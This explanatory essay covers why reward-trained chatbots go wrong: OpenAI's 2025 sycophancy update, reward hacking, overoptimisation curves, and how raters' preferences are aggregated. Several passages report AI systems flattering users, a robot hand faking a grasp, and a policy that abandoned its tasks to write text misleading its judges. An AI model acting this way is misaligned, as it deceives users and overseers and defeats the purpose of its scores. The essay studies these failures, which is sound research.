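OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which measure such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward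 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights can do this even if every rating stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the training program adds up two weighted signals. A candid reply gets 8 from the primary signal and 3 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply gets 4 and 9.

| Weights (primary, thumbs) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
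|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery. The sum is compensatory, so enough approval makes up for the missing candour.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user who clicks thumbs-up on praise for a business plan doesn't yet know whether the business will succeed.

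OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had flagged sycophancy as something to look for. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

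The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between responses, and how much people used the model. The new reward signal measured similar things, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

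### How training finds the flaws in a score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Training can produce it whenever the policy's responses vary and some of them are scored wrongly, even though the name suggests a cunning agent.

Suppose that one in 20 of the starting model's replies opens with a compliment, and that a compliment adds 0.3 to the score without making the reply any more useful. Training maximises the score minus a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this penalty as a guard against errors in the reward model. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, replies that open with a compliment become 20 times as likely relative to the others and make up 51% of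 the total. With β at 0.05, they make up 95%.

The score can be wrong because the reward model fails to predict which response people would choose, or because people choose a response that isn't really better. The second problem occurred when OpenAI used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball, and the people judging it approved.

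The thumbs-up data seem to have caused trouble mostly in the second way, since users did like the flattery. More data of the same kind would have helped the reward model predict users' approval more accurately, including their approval of flattery, so it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### A true score that rises and then falls

The classic measurements of overoptimisation deal with the other kind of error, in which a reward model mispredicts its raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers could optimise against a reward model before the responses got worse. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on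 most of those labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the KL divergence, the same quantity that the KL penalty limits. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 10 responses gives 1.40. They called the square root of this number d, and found that two formulas fitted the true score well:

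best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting model scores 0. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both α and β depend on the proxy. The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, so the last column assumes a proxy score of 1.2 × d.

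| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.42 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 2.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 3.80 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), which here means choosing from about 43 responses. At 60,000 responses, it has fallen four-fifths from its peak, but a developer who could see only the last column would think the responses were still improving.

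The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and then falls, peaking at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a similar result, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Different methods can therefore reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation.

One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a far lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Single prompts don't follow the curve neatly, though. Out of 30,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

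Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but a larger policy didn't overoptimise any more than a smaller one. Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

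The 2022 study didn't establish how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable true score grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies that square root by only 1.4. Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that limit therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million.

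### When the judge is fooled too

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

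Policies trained against the judges that didn't reason followed the old pattern. Most ended up with the full 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. These judges had agreed well with the gold judge on ordinary responses. One with 14 billion parameters scored about 88 out of 100 for agreement, but it still failed once a policy had trained against it.

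With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's marks kept rising, but when the researchers read one policy's outputs, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was producing text that misled the judge into giving high marks. The same method worked on the gold judge and on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where this small policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing.

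This result complicates testing with a gold model. In 2022, the gap between proxy and gold scores revealed the problem. Here the gold judge shared the weakness, so there was no gap, and people had to read the outputs to notice the problem. OpenAI's expert testers had played a similar role in April 2025.

Reward hacking remains a problem in training the most advanced models, where the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Qi, Wright and colleagues say in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that the industry has no general solution. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in a 2026 assessment of security incidents that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it was working to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour.

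### The limits of a KL penalty

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sorts most remedies into those that make the reward model more robust and those that restrict how far the policy can move. The KL penalty is the standard restriction.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. A policy trained with the penalty converged sooner, but its true score at any given KL divergence was no better than that of a policy trained without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent reward hacking in their experiments either.

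*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but it does not correct the score. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs have managed without one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed mathematically that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare responses get scores that are enormously too high. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one nonsense response a score of a million, and the starting model produces that response once in a billion replies. If the policy produces it once in 10,000 replies instead, the average score rises by 100 and the KL divergence by only about 0.001. Almost every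 reply is the same as before, so the model is no more useful despite its much higher average score. Kwa and colleagues tested some reward models that didn't seem to have errors of this kind, but warned that future sources of reward might.

A KL penalty can even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which training was already suppressing a hack without a penalty. A strong KL penalty cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it kept the policy close to the starting model's mixture of correct answers and hacks. Other restrictions may work better than a KL penalty, as a penalty on steep gradients during training did in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most clearly when the reward model was weak.

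### When could a proxy be safe?

A simple score could avoid these problems if it were incomplete but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when that is possible. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, raising the score can never lower the true reward.

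"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot must clean each room fully or not at all, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has both a higher proxy score and a lower true value than another.

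This no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on the proxy, and its true value is also 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, but its true value is 1. The worse robot therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general for the standard mathematical model of an agent in a finite environment. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. This is still true when comparing only policies that already score well. But if the agent must choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Language models are much closer to the first case, because they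 choose their words by probability and training adjusts those probabilities continuously.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any reversed pair, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. It also counts excellent policies that score badly, which do no harm if training never finds them. Later work uses looser definitions. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a proxy that is correlated with the true reward as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the starting policy. In the best-of-n example above, the true score peaks at 43 responses but doesn't drop below the starting level until about 180,000.

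*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how bad the outcome could be with an imagined agent that sets the switches at a railway junction. Its values match people's exactly for three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so it chooses that one. The paper shows only that such a proxy for people's values can exist, and doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

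Cross and colleagues take this as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises. They mention quantilisers, which pick at random from the top portion of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A maximiser always picks it, but a quantiliser that draws from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it.

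### Players and policies

A player who wants to exploit a meter has to learn how it works. Ieldra wrote a long guide to the persuasion rule in *Mass Effect 2* because other players couldn't work it out. A policy can exploit a reward model without knowing how it works, because training makes high-scoring behavior more common. OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on GPT-4o having known that the thumbs-up button existed.

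Training can also push a policy toward high-scoring behavior without the policy having any desire for the score. In *The Great Fire*, most players ignored the meter when the right choice was clear, and some objected to being scored at all. A policy in training can't do either. If cruelty scored well and the policy sometimes produced it, the training algorithm would make it more common.

A policy fails to exploit a loophole only if it never finds it, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. In the experiments with reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. A policy has no guide like the ones players use to look up loopholes, but it can make up for that with a vast number of attempts.

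AI developers have more ways to respond than game designers do. BioWare revised its persuasion rules too, but players of *Mass Effect 2* had to wait for the 2021 remaster, 11 years after the game came out. AI developers can collect new ratings of whatever the policy has started to produce and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the possible gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.3 in the reinforcement-learning formula, one run to d = 10 gives a true score of 3.1, while four runs of 2.5 each, with a new reward model before each one, give a total of 7.3. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also leaves out the raters' own mistakes, though raters who like flattery would keep rewarding it in every round.

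Developers can also combine several scores. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles (groups of reward models trained to judge the same thing) reduced overoptimisation. A cautious approach is to take the group's lowest score, so that a response has to score well on every model. That helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if they all overrate compliments. Unlike another model in an ensemble, the thumbs-up signal measured something new, and it reduced the influence of the signal that had been restraining flattery. *Fallout: New Vegas* combines karma with separate reputations, though players can still work on each in turn.

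Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but developers need some independent sign that quality has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could use their gold model for this, but the results of OpenAI's tests mostly looked good. When OpenAI noticed the problem, it restored the older model. *Fallout 3* similarly stops counting karma at +1,000, so giving away more water earns nothing, but the player keeps the karma from the first 40 bottles.

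### Which kinds of gaming carry over

The complaint that players game the meter also applies to reward models, although there training produces the gaming and no one has to intend it. How well the complaint applies depends on what the player is doing.

Repeating an easy act for points is the karma exploit with the closest counterpart in reward models. A policy can add length or compliments to a response if each addition raises the score, and it can do the same on every prompt. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from their deceptive policy and found the same strategy throughout. The policy can't save up credit the way a player does with water, but the strategy raises the score each time. A game can award points for an act only once, but a reward model that scores one response at a time can't, because it has no record of the others.

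Players also commit to one extreme because the game rewards it, and RLHF can produce a similar result in a different way. *Mass Effect 2* rewarded consistency by locking dialogue behind a ratio. RLHF has no such thresholds, so a policy can praise one user and correct the next if those replies score best. But a reward model may be unable to tell when praise is deserved. If praise usually raises the score, training can then push the policy towards praising everyone, including the people who most need to hear that they are wrong.

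A player can choose an option because the game labels it good only if the player sees the label before choosing. In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes its response before the reward model scores it, so it has no "+15 Good" label to read. A model could do something similar if it learned to predict the score and came to aim for a high one, but we don't need to assume this to explain GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

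## Preference scores from raters who disagree: what the data leave out

*Fallout: New Vegas* awards the same karma for killing a raider whether the player is protecting a town or killing for fun. A reward model has more information because it reads the whole conversation before it scores a reply. Suppose a chatbot recommends the standard dose of paracetamol to one user who has a headache and to another who has mentioned liver disease. A karma table would need a separate rule for the second user. A reward model can score the same reply high in one conversation and low in the other, if it has learned the difference from its training comparisons.

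A reward model typically learns from records that each contain a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Each record leaves out who the rater was, why they chose that response, how strongly they preferred it, and what happened to anyone who acted on it.

### How a reward model settles disagreements

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' honest feedback. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so they mark those replies down, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less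 often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that training on the Bradley–Terry loss gives a higher score to the response that won more often. This follows because training stops improving the scores once each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches the rate at which raters chose it, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response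 any score.

A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three of five raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, B beats A by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five raters prefer A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
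| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have scored highest. The scores therefore depend partly on which responses the developers compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem with language models because they tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as a separate alternative.

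Many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, which looks like tidying the data. In this example, it would make A the winner again, because A wins both of its head-to-head contests and B wins only one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, so none of them is neutral.

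Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's three supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, and it can pick the response that does less good. If 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, A wins even though B may do more good overall.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
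|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If raters choose response A over response B 60% of the time, the reward model scores A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then widens the 60–40 split. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A about 98% of the time.

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other. Collecting more comparisons would not reveal this difference in strength, because the raters would make the same choices if the 60% felt strongly and the 40% barely cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone.

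The averages in the table make sense only if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. Multiplying the majority's values by ten, to 10 for A and 9 for B, wouldn't change any of their choices, but A would then average 6 and B 5.8. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless has no grounds for saying that the reward model chose the worse response.

The example also assumes that raters always pick the response they like better. People who barely prefer A may sometimes pick B. If the minority always choose B, A wins only if the majority choose A more than five times in six. Raters' inconsistency can therefore reveal something about how strongly they feel.

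### Helpful or harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A response that some raters love and others hate should get a wide range.

One Anthropic dataset mixes two kinds of judgement. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on the combined data gets no information about which question a rater was answering.

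The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Type of score | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
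| Single | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its predicted range, the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below. Predicting the range didn't help by itself. Suppose a harmful reply averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher average, but its low end is −3.2, compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

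The method could also detect that information was missing from the data. In one version, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

These 2023 results cover reward models scoring the jailbreaks of the time, and the researchers didn't go on to train a chatbot with the scores. The hidden context was also unusually easy to recover, because a developer can record which question each rater answered. Differences in raters' values are harder to record, and a developer can't tell from a wide range of scores what caused it. Judging replies by the low end of the range also gives a near-veto to any group that strongly dislikes a reply. This would protect the minority in the 60–40 example, but also a group of fanatics.

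### Asking raters how much it matters

Karma tables record how much each act counts, though crudely. In *Fallout 3*, destroying Megaton counts 20 times as much as giving away a bottle of water because a designer set those values. A reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from how often raters agree.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, explain how recording only which response won can mislead developers choosing between two versions of a model. Suppose the first version corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the second is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second version wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method can always find the preferred model from wins and losses alone. When they followed 100 test comparisons through a training run, the average result improved but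 27% of the comparisons got worse. Training improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, without any information about which mattered more.

Five raters gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to replace one response in a pair with the other. They said this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing between the two. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the amounts weren't just noise.

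Nobody actually paid, though, and the researchers rescaled the amounts so that every rater's answers had the same spread. This keeps one rater who names very large amounts from dominating the results, but it also treats all raters as if they cared equally about the whole set of questions. A student who needs the Pell Grant and one who has little interest in it might not have the same spread.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

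Sometimes the raters' majority preferences don't form a ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for A, B and C are equal, so the reward model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, as if nobody had a preference.

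*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single score can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also shows that, with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This result assumes that raters' rankings are partly random, so it may overstate the problem when nearly everyone agrees on which answers are bad. A cycle among the worst answers would also do little harm.

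Replacing people with AI judges might not remove the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models' choices can also form cycles, and explains these as the result of a mixture of several consistent rankings.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not scoring responses. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then trains two policies against each other, each to produce the response the model predicts people would prefer. With the three raters above, the best strategy is to give each response a third of the time.

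Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the 60–40 example. Most raters prefer A to B, so the policy always gives A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens however narrow the majority is. With a 51–49 split, the policy gives the first response every time, unless a penalty holds it back. If two raters in a hundred then switch to the second response, the policy always gives that one instead.

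Even so, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit when every user gets the same treatment and each rater makes one comparison. The guarantee is a limit on distortion, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the policy provides. Choosing A in the 60–40 example gives a distortion of 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6. If raters choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 73% of the time, Nash learning's distortion can't exceed about 1.08, given enough data. If they do so 99% of the time, the limit rises to about 2.3. More consistent raters weaken the guarantee because they make too few mistakes to show how strongly they feel. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, by a factor of about two or more when raters are very consistent.

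### Keeping more than one score

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement in the reward itself by training several reward models and giving each a weight. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have about 60% of the total weight. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters are.

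One study tested groups of up to eight reward models on four datasets, in which the average share of raters siding with the majority ranged from 63% to 84%. Two to four models were often enough to match the split between raters better than any single score could. But the study counted a single score only as a vote for one response or the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.41 between two responses' scores predicts a 60–40 split, so a single score doesn't always hide the disagreement, but that information is lost when developers train a policy to maximize the score.

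Developers could train one policy for each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Kim and colleagues also aim to give each answer in proportion to the number of raters who favour it, and they limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Proportional answers make sense for story ideas but less so for medical questions, where a chatbot would give the wrong advice to one patient in five if 20% of raters believed it.

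Another approach is to give different people different answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 proposal, describes each rater by a set of weights on a few shared reward functions. According to the proposal, developers can learn a new person's weights from very few comparisons.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much it can help to use information about which group a user belongs to. Suppose half of a chatbot's users get a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, but one that takes each user's group into account can average 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best single option would have given it 28% more enjoyment than it got under Nash learning, but only 8% more than it got under the paper's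 method (a distortion of 1.28 versus 1.08). Without information about users that predicts what they want, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

Discovering groups of raters from the data is difficult. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons between two responses can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe work in which two comparisons from each rater were enough, under further assumptions. A developer who wants to study disagreement should therefore at least record which comparisons came from the same person.

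### The case for a single score

A chatbot usually gives one answer to a question, so its developer has to settle disagreements among raters somehow. Averaging also reduces noise. If one response is better and each rater independently recognises this 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Giving each response a single score also makes good use of limited data. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 scores, so each comparison helps to predict many others.

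According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, averaging works if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The reward model then ranks responses by average benefit. Slips by tired raters might meet this condition, but the college applicants' family income doesn't, because it affects how they judge replies about the Pell Grant much more than how they judge most other replies.

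How developers should treat a 60–40 split among raters depends on why the raters disagree. If they all want the same thing and some of them are wrong, developers should trust the majority, but if they want different things, following the majority means taking a side. Developers can't distinguish these cases from a single comparison per rater. Asking the same raters again would help, since those who were guessing would often change their answers, while those with opposing values would mostly repeat them.

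Some researchers try to model one person's preferences rather than a group's. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that a preference probability of 60% should express a single decision maker's uncertainty about which response they prefer, not the share of people who prefer one response. Whitfill and Slocum take the developer's preferences as the target. On this view, raters' judgments are evidence about what the developer wants rather than votes.

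Giving each group its own answer also has drawbacks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split among raters.

### Raters and game designers

In a game, the designers decide what counts as good, so players who disagree know who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to trace in RLHF because nobody chooses the score of any particular response. Raters judge the responses, but the developer hires them, writes their instructions, selects the prompts and decides how to combine the results. The developer's role therefore seems much like the game designer's, with less control over each verdict. The jailbreak test suggests how much the instructions can matter. The reward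 model trained on judgements of helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on judgements of harmlessness.

*AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that fitting a single reward to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. A rule written by a designer may be crude, but it presumably reflects what at least one person intended.

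AI judges make it even harder to tell whose standard a preference score reflects. Song reports that they tend to favour responses from their own family of models and whichever response they see first. Using a single AI judge can also hide disagreement among the people affected.

*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues against using pooled preferences as the main training target, because people often reward agreement and confidence over accuracy. It proposes that developers train for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow for differences in values only within those limits. Developers would then be more like game designers, openly deciding which values are non-negotiable. The paper also proposes judging advice by its results where possible, such as whether a business succeeds rather than whether its founder liked the plan. Those results would supply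 some of the context raters lack when they choose. Similarly, *Fallout 3* sets the karma for the Tenpenny Tower peace deal before the massacre that follows.

Reward models therefore lose a different kind of context from karma tables. They can account for the circumstances of an act far better, but they lose the circumstances of the judgement, including how strongly people felt, which a karma table is at least meant to quantify. Recording more about raters would recover some of this, though developers would still have to decide whose preferences should prevail. Players can see a game's karma message and object to it, but a chatbot user who receives answer A has no way of knowing that 40% of the raters strongly preferred B.

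## The "reward is enough" dispute: whether one number can hold several values

Even a single rater may want several things from a chatbot, such as real help and protection from harm. A reward model has to combine them into one score. Critics of karma meters complain that a dilemma loses its substance when a game turns it into points. AI researchers have similarly argued about whether one number can represent everything an agent should aim for.

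In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that an agent could develop intelligence and its associated abilities by maximising a reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept much of this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), but argue that a single scalar reward is insufficient and that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective.

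### The case for each side

Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. In a world as complicated as ours, the agent would collect more pebbles if it understood tides, used vehicles, persuaded people to help and perhaps founded a company, so a very simple reward could call for a wide range of abilities. They add, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases, which don't usually generalise.

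Evolution may be the best evidence for their view. It selects for one thing, reproductive success, and has produced animals that balance hunger, thirst, fear and attachment to their young. An agent trained on one reward might likewise develop several goals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it is more practical to build in separate goals.

They also argue that animals don't pursue a single objective. The brain may compare food and water on something like a common scale, but their relative value changes as the animal gets hungrier or thirstier. This is weak evidence against scalar rewards, because a scalar reward can also vary with hunger.

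Their practical arguments are stronger. Suppose a self-driving car receives separate rewards for speed, energy use and safety. It can learn how its actions affect all three, then adapt quickly if its owners decide that energy use matters more. After an accident, engineers can check how much safety the car gave up for speed. If the car had learned from a single total, the engineers would know only that the action it took had the highest expected score.

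Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. The pebble reward might well produce intelligence, but that intelligence would serve an aim nobody would endorse. Chatbot developers already have capable models and need a score that expresses what people want. The formal results are mostly about whether a single number can do that.

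### Three replies and two values

Suppose helpfulness and safety conflict on a user's question, and a developer scores three possible replies from 0 to 10 on each value. Reply A answers in full and is dangerous, B gives a cautious partial answer, and C refuses.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with 70% weight on helpfulness | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 30% weight on helpfulness | Lower of the two scores |
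|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The three sums are examples of linear scalarisation, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 4 and C scores 10 − 10w. B beats A only if w is below 0.4, and beats C only if w is above 0.6. No value of w meets both conditions, so B never has the highest weighted sum.

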